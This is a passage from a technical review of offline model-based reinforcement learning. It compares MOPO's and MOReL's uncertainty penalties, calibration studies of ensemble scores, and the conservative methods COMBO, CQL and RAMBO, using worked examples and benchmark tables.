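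Adding the penalty to an otherwise similar algorithm still raised the average score on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets for walking and hopping robots. The exception was a Hopper dataset that mixes expert and weaker runs, where the score fell from 56 to 24.

Two further tasks required behavior that the logs did not contain. In one, the logs came from HalfCheetah learning to run, and the researchers changed the rewards to favor jumping. The best logged run scored 1,809 under the new rewards, the policy trained without a penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017. In the other, the logs showed an Ant robot running straight ahead, and the policy had to make it run at a 30-degree angle. The best logged run scored 2,312, the policy trained without a penalty scored only 14, and MOPO scored 2,531.

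Since these robots exist only in a simulator, the researchers could compute the model's true error and use it as the penalty. This worked slightly better than most of the estimated scores, though MOPO's score did better on the jumping task. Disagreement between the networks' mean predictions worked about as well as MOPO's score on D4RL but worse on the two new tasks. Averaging the predicted standard deviations instead of taking the largest made almost no difference on the jumping task (4,166 against 4,141).

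### Ending the rollout instead

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a cutoff. It counts a state-action pair as known if the transition error there is guaranteed to be at most some small α, and as unknown otherwise. A rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every later step. Rewards at known pairs are unchanged. If real rewards lie between −R and R, setting κ to R makes HALT as bad as the worst possible future.

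The practical detector uses four networks that each predict the next state. It marks a state-action pair as unknown if the largest distance between any two predictions exceeds a tuned threshold.

For the idealized version, Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the altered model exceeds its real return by at most a small amount, which depends on α and on errors in the starting states. The altered model may also undervalue a policy by that amount plus up to a further 2R/(1 − γ) × E[γ^T], where T is the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, and this further undervaluation is up to 73 for a policy that always meets its first unknown pair at step 100 and up to 1.3 for one that always meets it at step 500.

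In tests on four MuJoCo robots, policies trained without the detector often got worse after a few hundred updates. Kidambi and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of exploitation. With the detector, learning was steadier, and the return in the altered model never rose far above the real return. A developer could therefore use the altered model's return as a cautious estimate of performance.

MOPO and MOReL treat risk differently. Suppose a shortcut adds 10 to the return but contains two uncertain steps, each with a penalty of 3 under MOPO. The shortcut is still worth taking under MOPO, for a net gain of 4, but it is worthless under MOReL if either step exceeds the uncertainty threshold. MOReL does not penalize a hundred steps just below its threshold, while MOPO penalizes each one.

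### Missing data and randomness

A prediction can be uncertain because the model has seen too little data (epistemic uncertainty) or because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty). More data reduces only the first. MOPO's theory calls for a penalty only on epistemic uncertainty, because the penalty is meant to account for transition error, which randomness alone doesn't cause. For example, a model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has zero transition error, even though the next toss is uncertain.

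According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods in MOPO's style typically use ensemble disagreement, which targets epistemic uncertainty. The original MOPO instead uses the standard deviations its networks predict, which represent randomness, because Yu and colleagues wanted their score to capture both randomness and epistemic uncertainty. The table shows how three scores change with three networks' predictions of a robot's speed. The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the average predicted variance and the variance of the predicted means.

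| Case | Means | Each predicted standard deviation | MOPO's score | MOReL's disagreement | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gusts, well covered by the logs | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Too little data | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.82 |
| All networks confident and in agreement | 2, 2, 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the first row, MOPO's score and the ensemble standard deviation penalize the policy for entering a situation that the model may predict perfectly. In the second, MOPO's score does not reflect the lack of data. The first fault does not show up on MuJoCo benchmarks, because their physics is deterministic. Any spread that a network predicts there comes from its own imperfect fit, so the spread can serve as a rough measure of error. On a noisy system, the same score would also penalize harmless randomness. Noise also causes problems for penalties based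 on ensemble disagreement, if the explanation for MOReL's failure on the Industrial Benchmark is right.

### How well the scores track error

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested how well MOPO's uncertainty score predicts the model's true error on the jumping and angled-running tasks in *COMBO*. They rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a straight line to predict the error from the score. The line predicted the error poorly on both tasks, although they show this in a plot and give no coefficient. They suggest that inaccurate uncertainty estimates may be the main reason MOPO did worse on these tasks than COMBO, their own method, which lowers estimated values on simulated data and needs no uncertainty score.

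The test is narrower than that conclusion, since it covers only one score, the largest predicted standard deviation, while the argument extends to MOReL, which uses disagreement. A straight line can also fit badly even when the score ranks the errors in roughly the right order. A penalty based on this score had greatly improved the returns on both tasks, so the score must have carried some useful information.

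Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six scores on HalfCheetah and Hopper in two ways. First they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured their errors on datasets that other policies had collected. For the second test they looked for exploitation directly:

1. Train policies in the model without any penalty.
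2. Select the five whose predicted return most exceeds their real return.
3. Run these policies in the model and record every score at every step.
4. Load each simulated state and action into the real simulator to find the true next state, and compare it with the model's prediction.

The table gives each score's Spearman and Pearson correlations with the squared error. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the values, while Pearson's measures how well a straight line fits them.

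| Score | HalfCheetah, other logs | Hopper, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
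| Ensemble variance | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| KL divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.02 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

The ensemble standard deviation and variance fit best overall, but only slightly better than MOReL's disagreement. The last two scores, which earlier methods had relied on, are nearly useless on HalfCheetah, so avoiding them matters far more than choosing among the first four.

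These results only partly address COMBO's criticism. MOPO's score ranks errors reasonably well, and better scores exist. But for policies that exploit the model in HalfCheetah, the score's linear correlation with error is 0.42, so a linear fit explains only about 18% of the variation in error. This is consistent with the poor fit in COMBO's plots. Lu and colleagues conclude that detecting the errors that arise in actual training needs further work.

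Their test may also make the scores look better than they are, because the exploiting policies were trained without a penalty. Training against a penalty can push a policy toward states where the score is low and the predicted reward is too high, so the correlation along its rollouts could be weaker.

Lu and colleagues also found that the successful uncertainty scores follow the model's error more closely than they follow distance from the logged data. Such a score may be low far from the data if the model extrapolates well there, and an uncertainty penalty is supposed to let the policy use those regions.

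### Tests on a model of a walking robot

The strongest practical evidence for ensemble penalties comes from RWM-U, a follow-up to the learned ANYmal D model that Singh rebuilt. RWM-U trained policies from recorded data with an ensemble penalty, and these policies were run on a real ANYmal D and a real Unitree G1 humanoid. They outperformed policies trained in a learned model without the penalty, but their success does not show that the uncertainty scores are accurate.

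*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the scores separately, using the code, recording and trained model that the developers released for ANYmal D. The model has five output heads on one shared recurrent network. The uncertainty score at each step is the standard deviation of the heads' mean predictions, and training subtracts it from the reward with a weight of 1. Singh ran the model forward from 20 non-overlapping stretches of the recording and compared its predictions with what had happened.

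Over 100 steps, the length of the rollouts used for policy training, the score's rank correlation with the error was 0.90. Much of this correlation could arise because both quantities grow along a rollout, so Singh compared the score with a plain count of steps. The score did better at every horizon from eight steps on. In Singh's later audit, the correlation was still 0.42 with both the rollout and the number of steps held fixed.

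The score underestimated the size of the errors. If errors follow a bell curve and the spread is right, 68% of them fall within one standard deviation. Only 16% did at one step, and 4.6% at 100 steps. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step, 31 times at 100 steps and 42 times at 368 steps.

Singh identifies three causes:

- The spread is too small even for a single step from a recorded state, where no error has accumulated. The squared error there is 174 times what the spread implies.
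- The heads share most of their network, with 89% of each member's parameters identical to every other member's. They can disagree only about what the shared part passes on to them. Among models that Singh trained, the squared error at one step was 7.6 times too large for ensembles with a shared network and 2.6 times for fully separate ones, though this comparison rests on four trajectories.
- The released evaluation code averages the heads' predictions at each step and feeds this average back to all of them. Their separate errors never have a chance to drift apart. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

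The heads also predict standard deviations, which RWM-U reports but leaves out of the penalty. These were 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. The training loss causes this because it squares the distance between a sample from the predicted distribution and the recorded outcome y. For a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is lowest at σ = 0 however random the data are. A penalty like MOPO's would have been useless in this model, and developers who use predicted standard deviations should check for this fault first.

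The tests cover one robot, one gait and a recording of simulated motion. The recording may have been part of the released model's training data, so the results can't be treated as results on unseen data.

### Uncertainty is not the same as danger

A model may be certain that the next step ends in a crash, so low disagreement does not mean that an action is safe. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested disagreement as a warning of danger. A simulated robot had to cross a ten-meter arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, guided by 32 laser distance readings. At each step, a planner compared 50 candidate action sequences in a learned model and chose the one with the lowest sum of final distance to the goal and a weighted risk term. Wang varied only the risk term and ran 200 episodes per setting.

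| Risk term | Collisions at weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among three networks | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past episodes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest laser distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalizing disagreement did not reduce collisions and may have caused more of them, though the rise from 26% to 34% was only 16 episodes in 200. The correlation between disagreement and collisions was 0.108. A state that led to a collision had higher disagreement than one that did not 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wang's explanation is that disagreement is high where motion is hard to predict, for example where an obstacle is out of view, while collisions happen at the edges of obstacles. Avoiding unpredictable areas can push the robot into predictable paths close to a wall.

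This experiment measured collisions, not model error, so it does not contradict the correlations that Lu and colleagues found. At weight 0, the cost also contained no term for collisions. In MOPO's formula, the predicted reward is supposed to account for known dangers, and the penalty covers only the possibility that the prediction is wrong. Wang's result is a reason not to rely on an uncertainty penalty for a safety objective that the reward lacks. Wang limits the finding to settings where the robot cannot observe everything and failures are abrupt, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better elsewhere.

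### When every network agrees and is wrong

Disagreement between the networks shows how much a prediction depends on random details of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. It cannot reveal a mistake that all the networks share. In the earlier example of the windy plane, all the networks could learn that movement is always straight and then make the same wrong prediction about the gap in the wall.

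Larger ensembles and more logs of the same kind do not help if the networks lack the right inputs. If the recorded state leaves out the surface under a robot's feet, every network learns the average effect of an action over all surfaces, so they all make similar errors on ice. Singh calls this model inadequacy and points out that the spread among an ensemble's members does not measure it.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case in which the state and the action each appear in the data but never together. A network can still give a sharp prediction for the combination. In one of the paper's tests, the entropy of the model's prediction, a common measure of its spread, gave no warning before any of 20 falls.

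An alternative method has the network output an amount of evidence S alongside its prediction. The doubt about a transition is W/(W + S), where W is a constant. With W = 2, evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 1%, and evidence of 6 gives 25%. Training rewards accurate predictions on observed transitions and pulls S toward zero everywhere else. During a rollout, the method multiplies the trust (1 − doubt) across steps, so that later rewards count for less. If trust is 95% at each step, the product after 20 steps is 36%.

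This measure, S, gave a warning before all 20 falls. In a navigation task, acting on it reduced the steps to the goal from 362 to 190. But S is the output of a trained network rather than a count of past examples, so it too could be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

### What a penalty weight can correct

Suppose the model correctly predicts a reward of 1 for action A but predicts 1.2 for action B, which is really worth 0. If the uncertainty scores are 0.01 for A and 0.03 for B, any penalty weight λ above 10 makes A the better choice. If both scores were ten times as large, any λ above 1 would be enough. A constant error in the scale of the scores is therefore harmless if the developer can find the right weight.

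If the scores are reversed, with 0.03 for A and 0.01 for B, raising λ only increases B's lead, so no positive λ can correct the ranking. If all the networks agree about B and its score is zero, raising λ does not lower B's penalized reward.

RWM-U's scores fall between these cases because they rank errors well, but their scale changes along the rollout. A weight that corrects the shortfall at one step would be 4.7 times too small at 100 steps. This matters if the developer treats the score as the distance between the simulated and the real robot. MOPO's penalty only has to cover the error that each new step adds, since summing the penalties over the rollout accounts for accumulation. For that purpose, the relevant shortfall is the factor of 6.6 at one step, which a weight could correct. However, Singh could measure it only from recorded states, and a trained policy may reach other states.

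Even a separate correction for each horizon leaves some large errors uncovered. Singh fitted such corrections on nine of the recording's ten episodes and tested them on the tenth. The share of errors within one standard deviation was close to the 68% expected from a normal distribution, but at 100 steps only 84% fell within two standard deviations, compared with the expected 95%. MOPO's guarantee requires the score to cover the error at every state and action, and a policy that exploits the model's errors benefits most from the largest ones.

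A weight that suits one ensemble may also be wrong for another. Singh trained new five-head models on up to 6 million steps from a separate physics simulation. Their heads disagreed more than the released model's, but Singh kept the same penalty weight. In one of these models, simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to a single step over 2,000 policy updates, because the penalty had grown larger than the reward for walking. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.2 at every step, for example, an episode of 228 steps is worth about −46 before discounting, and one that ends after a single step is worth −0.2, so the best policy is to end the episode at once. Singh traced part of the failure to mistakes in training the new models.

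## COMBO: lowering values on simulated data without estimating uncertainty

Yu and colleagues designed COMBO to avoid estimating uncertainty, although it is often grouped with uncertainty penalties. They changed how the value function is trained, so that COMBO lowers the estimated value of what the policy does in the learned model and raises the estimated value of the behavior recorded in the logs. In *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, He (2023) discusses COMBO alongside MOPO and MOReL and notes that, unlike them, it needs no uncertainty estimate.

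### The training procedure

Like MOPO, COMBO fits an ensemble to the logs and rolls out the policy in it, but it stores the predicted rewards without a penalty. Yu and colleagues trained seven networks, kept the five that did best on held-out steps, and ran rollouts of 1 to 25 steps depending on the task.

The new part is the update of the value function Q. It uses a mixture of steps, a fraction f from the logs and the rest from rollouts, and it also lowers Q on simulated state-action pairs and raises it on logged pairs. The update minimizes

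β × (average Q over simulated pairs − average Q over logged pairs) + ½ × average over the mixture of (Q − target)²

The target is the reward for the step plus γ times the current estimate of the next state's value. The coefficient β sets how strongly COMBO lowers and raises values. (The behavior policy, written β in the KL formulas, is π_b from here on.)

### The penalty on a single pair

Three frequencies determine what happens to a given state-action pair. Let ρ be the share of simulated visits that fall on the pair, and d its share of the logged visits. If the rollouts come from the current policy, the pair's share of the training mixture is d_f = f d + (1 − f) ρ. Suppose also that the value function is a table with a separate entry for each pair. The part of the objective that involves one entry is then

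β(ρ − d) Q + ½ d_f (Q − target)²

Setting its derivative to zero gives the new value:

Q = target − β(ρ − d)/d_f

If f = 0.5 and a state-action pair receives 2% of simulated visits but never occurs in the logs, then ρ = 0.02, d = 0 and d_f = 0.01, so the penalty is 2β. If the pair instead accounts for 3% of logged visits, d_f is 0.025 and the penalty is −0.01β/0.025, or −0.4β. A negative penalty raises the pair's value above its target.

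For any pair absent from the logs, the penalty is βρ/((1 − f)ρ), which simplifies to β/(1 − f). The number of simulated visits cancels out, and the formula does not include the model's accuracy, so a pair whose outcome the model predicts perfectly receives the same penalty as one it predicts badly. The penalty is 2β at f = 0.5 and 5β at f = 0.8, the two values of f that Yu and colleagues used.

Suppose the model correctly predicts a reward of 5 for an unlogged action A and wrongly predicts 6 for an unlogged action B, which is worth 0. COMBO lowers both values by 2β, so B stays ahead of A for every β. A penalty based on ensemble disagreement could reverse this order if the ensemble disagreed more about B. COMBO can, however, rank a logged action above both. If action C is worth 4 and the rollouts take it exactly as often as the logs do, its penalty is zero, and it ranks first for any β above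 1.

COMBO penalizes even logged actions if the policy takes them more often than the behavior policy did. At the junction where the behavior policy turns left and right equally often, a policy that always turns left has ρ = 1 and d = 0.5 for left turns, counting only visits to the junction. Each left turn then incurs a penalty of 0.67β, even if the logs contain thousands of them, while the value of a right turn rises by 2β. A support constraint would affect neither turn.

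The constant β/(1 − f) is exact for this idealized version. In practice, Yu and colleagues usually drew the states for the penalty from the mixture of logged and simulated states, and they gave more weight to actions with higher estimated values. If this gives 2% of the weight to an unlogged pair that receives only 0.5% of the rollout visits, the penalty at f = 0.5 is 8β instead of 2β. The practical method can therefore penalize actions more when they have high estimated values and are rare in the rollouts. A neural network also shares parameters between pairs, so lowering one value changes others.

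### Between the two safeguards

The update resembles MOPO's, since subtracting an amount from the target has the same effect as subtracting it from the reward. But MOPO computes the amount from the networks' predictions, while COMBO computes it from how often a state-action pair occurs under the policy and in the logs.

Averaging COMBO's penalty over the simulated visits shows what it measures. Write ν for the average of (ρ − d)/d_f. Since ρ − d_f = f(ρ − d), this average can be rewritten as

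ν = (1/f) × Σ (ρ − d_f)²/d_f

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. The sum is the Pearson χ² divergence between the simulated visits and the training mixture, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For f above 0, it is zero only if the policy's simulated visits match the logs. Yu and colleagues show that COMBO in effect maximizes a policy's return minus βν/(1 − γ). They compute this return in an environment that follows the logged transitions with weight f and the learned model with weight 1 − f.

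On this reading, COMBO penalizes distance from the data over states and actions together, which places it between behavior regularization and uncertainty penalties. Like behavior regularization, it penalizes the policy for leaving the logged behavior whether or not the model is accurate there. Like an uncertainty penalty, it applies to individual simulated steps and lets the policy enter new states if the predicted reward is high enough. This placement is an inference from the formula. Yu and colleagues describe COMBO as using neither explicit policy regularization nor uncertainty estimation. Among the methods described so far, COMBO is most similar to the visitation regularizer of Yang and colleagues.

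The classifications in two other papers are consistent with separating COMBO from uncertainty penalties. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) lists MOPO, MOReL and two later methods, but not COMBO, as examples of explicit uncertainty penalties. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOPO's penalty and COMBO's update as separate components that a developer can combine. Combining them could separate actions A and B in the example above if the uncertainty scores ranked the two actions correctly.

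### Conservative Q-learning

COMBO extends conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed for training without a learned model. CQL takes all its states from the logs. In those states, it lowers the values of actions that the trained policy would choose and raises the values of the logged actions. With a table of values, the penalty on an action is

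β × (π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1)

If the behavior policy turns left half the time and the trained policy turns left 90% of the time, CQL lowers the value of a left turn by 0.8β and raises the value of a right turn by the same amount. The average penalty over the trained policy's own choices is 0.64β. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this average corresponds to the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies.

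Kumar and colleagues prove that training on these values has the same solution as an explicit form of behavior regularization. The resulting policy maximizes its return in a model built from counts of logged transitions, minus β/(1 − γ) times the average divergence in the states it visits in that model. CQL is therefore similar to the value penalty in BRAC, but it uses a different divergence and no clone. COMBO's average penalty has the same form, but it compares visits to states and actions, while CQL compares only the choice of action within each state.

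Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar link to the KL penalty. They show that a variant of CQL, with a different loss function and a penalty coefficient of exactly 1, produces the same policy as estimating the behavior policy's values and then improving on that policy once under a KL penalty. The proof assumes a table of values, positive rewards and exact targets. They list COMBO in the same family as CQL, but their proof covers only states from the logs, not COMBO's simulated states.

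CQL also avoids errors from cloning the behavior policy, which Kumar and colleagues consider a particular risk when the data come from several sources. On Walker2d logs that combine random and expert runs, CQL scored 91 on the D4RL scale, while BEAR scored 2, BRAC's two variants scored 0.2 and 3, and behavior cloning scored 1. However, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL's performance on Walker2d and HalfCheetah fell as the proportion of random data rose.

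### When COMBO's estimates are cautious

If the coefficient is large enough, then with high probability CQL does not overestimate the trained policy's value in any logged state. This guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so CQL may still overestimate the value of a single action.

COMBO's guarantee is weaker. For large enough β, the estimated value averaged over the starting states is, with high probability, at most the policy's real return. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a table of values, and logged rewards and transitions that converge to the real ones as data accumulate. It also requires a positive average penalty ν, because if ν is zero, raising β does not make the estimate more conservative on average. Yu and colleagues show that ν is never negative, grows with f, and is zero only if f = 0 or the simulated visits match the logs.

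COMBO may overestimate the values of individual states. The penalty averaged over the logged visits is negative unless the simulated visits match the logs, so COMBO pushes some logged values above their targets. This draws the policy back toward the logged data, but it also means a developer cannot treat the value of a particular state as a conservative estimate.

The phrase "large enough β" conceals a dependence on model error. In one form of the bound, the penalty has to outweigh a sampling error plus

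(1 − f) × [reward error + 2γR/(1 − γ) × transition error]

where rewards lie between −R and R. With R = 1, γ = 0.99, f = 0.5 and perfect reward prediction, a transition error of 1% contributes 0.99 at each step. That is about half the penalty on an unlogged pair when β = 1. COMBO does not need an error estimate for each pair, but a developer who wants the guarantee still needs to know roughly how wrong the model is in order to choose β.

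### The safe-improvement result

A second result compares the policy that COMBO produces with the behavior policy. With high probability, its real return is at least the behavior policy's return minus a quantity ζ, which has three parts:

- A sampling error, multiplied by f. It shrinks as the logs contain more visits to each state and grows as the trained policy moves away from the behavior policy.
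- The model's transition error, multiplied by 1 − f.
- A reduction of βC/(1 − γ), where C is a positive lower bound on how much larger ν is for the trained policy than for the behavior policy.

The result guarantees an improvement only if the third part exceeds the other two. This requires the trained policy's simulated visits to be farther from the logs than the behavior policy's simulated visits are. Yu and colleagues consider this reasonable because the model learned from the behavior policy's data and should reproduce that policy's visits fairly well.

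The COMBO paper suggests making β large enough for the third part to dominate. But a larger β shrinks C, because it pushes the trained policy toward the logs. The paper's inequality also limits the third part. The trained policy maximizes return minus βν/(1 − γ), so its extra penalty cannot exceed its extra return, which is at most 2R/(1 − γ). For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the third part is at most 200. At f = 0.5, the model-error part is 19,800 times the transition error. Even with no sampling error, the theorem can therefore guarantee an improvement only if the transition error is below about 1%.

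Changing f shifts the weight between the first two parts. With f near 1, the result is close to a guarantee for a model-free method, and with f near 0 it depends mostly on the learned model. A developer with little data but a good model would choose a low f. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues chose f with a rule that uses no real runs. They leave choosing it automatically from the model's error to future work.

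### When COMBO is less conservative than CQL

Yu and colleagues also give a condition under which COMBO's value estimates, averaged over logged states and the trained policy's actions there, are at least as high as CQL's. The average of the ratio π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) over state-action pairs from simulated rollouts must not exceed its average over logged states paired with the trained policy's actions.

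In the junction example, where the trained policy turns left 90% of the time and the behavior policy 50%, the average ratio at the junction is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64. Suppose the logged states are all such junctions, and the rollouts lead mostly to straight roads where both policies drive straight ahead. The ratio on those roads is 1, so the condition holds. It fails if the rollouts lead to states where the policies differ more than they do at the junction.

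Yu and colleagues expect the condition to hold in practice because rollouts consist mainly of states outside the logs, and COMBO penalizes values there rather than in logged states. That argument is incomplete because the condition depends on how much the policies differ in the simulated states, and the logs contain little or no evidence of what the behavior policy would do in states it never reached.

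The derivation also covers only the case f = 1, where the squared-error part of the update uses logged steps alone. Yu and colleagues omit the other cases because the terms are hard to interpret, but they ran COMBO with f set to 0.5 or 0.8. The result supports the idea that COMBO can be less conservative than CQL, but it does not prove this for the settings they used. It also compares estimated values, and a higher estimate does not necessarily lead to a better policy.

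### RAMBO: a model trained to be pessimistic

RAMBO also avoids uncertainty estimates, but it changes the learned model instead of adding a penalty to the values. In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) treat training as a game between the policy, which maximizes its return, and the model, which minimizes that return while remaining plausible given the logs. A model is plausible if its predictions stay close, on average over the logged pairs, to those of the model that fits the logs best. If the real environment is among the plausible models, a policy's return in the worst of them cannot exceed its real return. Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun had earlier proved that this holds with high probability under suitable assumptions.

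The practical algorithm first fits the model in the ordinary way. It then alternates between improving the policy in rollouts and updating the model to minimize

λ × (the policy's predicted return) − (average log-probability of the logged outcomes)

The first term shifts the model's probability toward next states and rewards that are worse than the value function predicts. The second keeps the model's predictions accurate on the logs. Where the logs have no data, only the first term applies directly, so the predictions there become pessimistic.

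Rigter and colleagues illustrate this with a task where the policy chooses a single action between −1 and 1, and higher next states bring higher rewards. The logs cover only actions from −0.3 to 0.3, and outcomes improve toward 0.3. The ordinary model extrapolates this trend, so a policy trained in it chooses an action near 1. After 15 rounds of RAMBO, the model predicts poor outcomes outside the logged range, and the policy chooses about 0.3, the best action the logs cover.

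RAMBO's pessimism has the same weakness as COMBO's penalty. The limit on plausible models applies only to logged state-action pairs, so RAMBO can replace a correct prediction elsewhere with a worse one. However, COMBO lowers the values of unlogged actions from the start, while RAMBO's value estimates begin too high and fall as the model changes.

Rigter and colleagues tested whether this matters on a one-step task whose logs cover four narrow bands of actions. The best band has an average reward of 1.5 and another has 1.25. Over 20 runs, RAMBO averaged 1.49 and COMBO 1.41. In one COMBO run they examined, the low values between the bands kept the policy in the 1.25 band, because every small change to its action had a lower estimated value. RAMBO's gradual approach avoided this problem more often. The difference is small, the task is artificial, and RAMBO's designers ran the comparison.

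RAMBO's weight λ is hard to set. Rigter and colleagues used 0.0003 or 0 on the D4RL datasets and reported that larger values could make training unstable, with extremely negative value estimates. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) varied λ on a HalfCheetah dataset that mixes expert and weaker runs. They found that value estimates were nearly the same at 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 but diverged to very negative numbers at 0.05 and 0.1, and they concluded that the adversarial term has little effect at the published weight.

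That conclusion does not hold for every dataset. Rigter and colleagues had also found almost no difference on the same HalfCheetah data, where the score was 93.7 with the term and 92.9 without it. But on a Hopper dataset from a partly trained policy, removing the term lowered the score from 92.8 to 47.5. Over all 12 walking and hopping datasets, removing it lowered the total from 826 to 694, although four of the 12 did best with λ = 0.

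Qiao and colleagues propose a replacement called ROMI, in which a distance ξ sets the degree of pessimism. For each logged step, ROMI samples states within ξ of the recorded next state and finds the lowest estimated value among them. It then trains the model to predict a next state with about that value. If a robot's recorded speed is 2.0 and ξ is 0.1, the model is trained to predict a speed with about the same value as the worst sampled speed between 1.9 and 2.1. A larger ξ gives more pessimistic predictions without the unstable gradient that RAMBO uses. But this training uses only logged steps, so its effect on unlogged actions depends on how the network generalizes. A predicted state can also have the right value but be the wrong state, and such errors can compound over a rollout. Qiao and colleagues therefore combine this objective with ordinary training on the recorded next states, and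 a second network sets the weight of each logged step.

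## Which safeguard gives up less improvement

Every safeguard blocks some changes that would exploit the model and some that would have been real improvements. Its conservatism is the real improvement it prevents. A single decision among three actions shows how much this can differ between methods:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the behavior policy | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Predicted return | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
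| Real return | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The model is right about A and B and badly wrong about C. The behavior policy earns about 0.52, and the best policy always takes B and earns 0.7. Without a safeguard, training produces a policy that takes C and earns 0.1.

With a coefficient of 0.1, the KL-regularized policy gives A a 51% probability, B 41% and C 8%, and its return is 0.55. Halving the coefficient to 0.05 raises C to 78% and lowers the return to 0.23. The best coefficient, about 0.12, gives a return of 0.553, barely above the return at 0.1, because any loosening that lets the policy move toward B also lets it move toward C.

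A support constraint with a threshold of 1% bars C but allows both A and B, so the policy takes B and earns 0.7. Any threshold between 0.1% and 9.9% has the same effect.

An uncertainty penalty with a weight of 1 lowers the three predicted returns to 0.48, 0.65 and 0.40. The policy again takes B and earns 0.7, as it would with any weight between about 0.55 and 6.7. The penalty doesn't need to cancel the whole error in C's predicted return for the policy to take B. C's penalized return of 0.40 is still well above its real return of 0.1, but below B's 0.65.

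### What each method needs to know

The result changes if the ensemble wrongly agrees about C, or if C is as good as the model predicts. The next table gives the real return in four cases. C's real value is either 0.1 (bad) or 1.0 (good), and the ensemble's disagreement about it is either 0.6 or 0.05.

| Safeguard | C bad, networks disagree | C bad, networks agree | C good, networks disagree | C good, networks agree |
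|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KL, coefficient 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| KL, coefficient 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Support constraint at 1% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty penalty, weight 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If the ensemble's disagreement tracks the model's error, the uncertainty penalty is the only safeguard that avoids C when C is bad and takes it when C is good. If the networks agree about a bad C, no penalty weight can rank B above C, because the disagreement is the same for both. A weight above 16.7 would make the policy switch to A.

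The support constraint never earns less than 0.7 here, but it gives up 0.3 whenever C is good. It needs only a rough estimate of the behavior policy. A log of 1,000 decisions would contain about 99 examples of B and one of C, which is enough to put B above a 1% threshold and C below it. But a cloned behavior policy that smooths its probabilities too much could still give C a probability of 2%, and the trained policy would then take C.

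None of these methods guards well against an error about a common action. If B's true value were 0.3, a policy trained with either the support constraint or the uncertainty penalty would still choose B and earn less reward than the behavior policy. Such an error is less likely because the logs contain many examples of B.

### Comparing the guarantees

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, analyze both kinds of safeguard in one framework. They begin with a bound that holds for any search guided by an imperfect score. Let J(π) be a policy's real return, Ĵ(π) the score that training maximizes (the predicted return minus any penalty), π\* the best policy and π̂ the policy with the highest score. Then

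J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ min over π of [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π)] + max over π of [Ĵ(π) − J(π)]

The first term is small if at least one good policy has a score close to its real return. The second is small only if no policy has a score far above its real return, which is much harder to achieve. Without a penalty, the bound in the three-action example is (0.7 − 1.0) + 0.9 = 0.6, which equals the loss from choosing C. An uncertainty penalty with a weight of 1.5 is at least as large as the error on C, and it lowers B's score to 0.625. The second term therefore falls to zero, and the bound falls to 0.075.

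For an uncertainty penalty at full strength, Buckman and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ min over π of [J(π\*) − J(π) + 2μ(π)]
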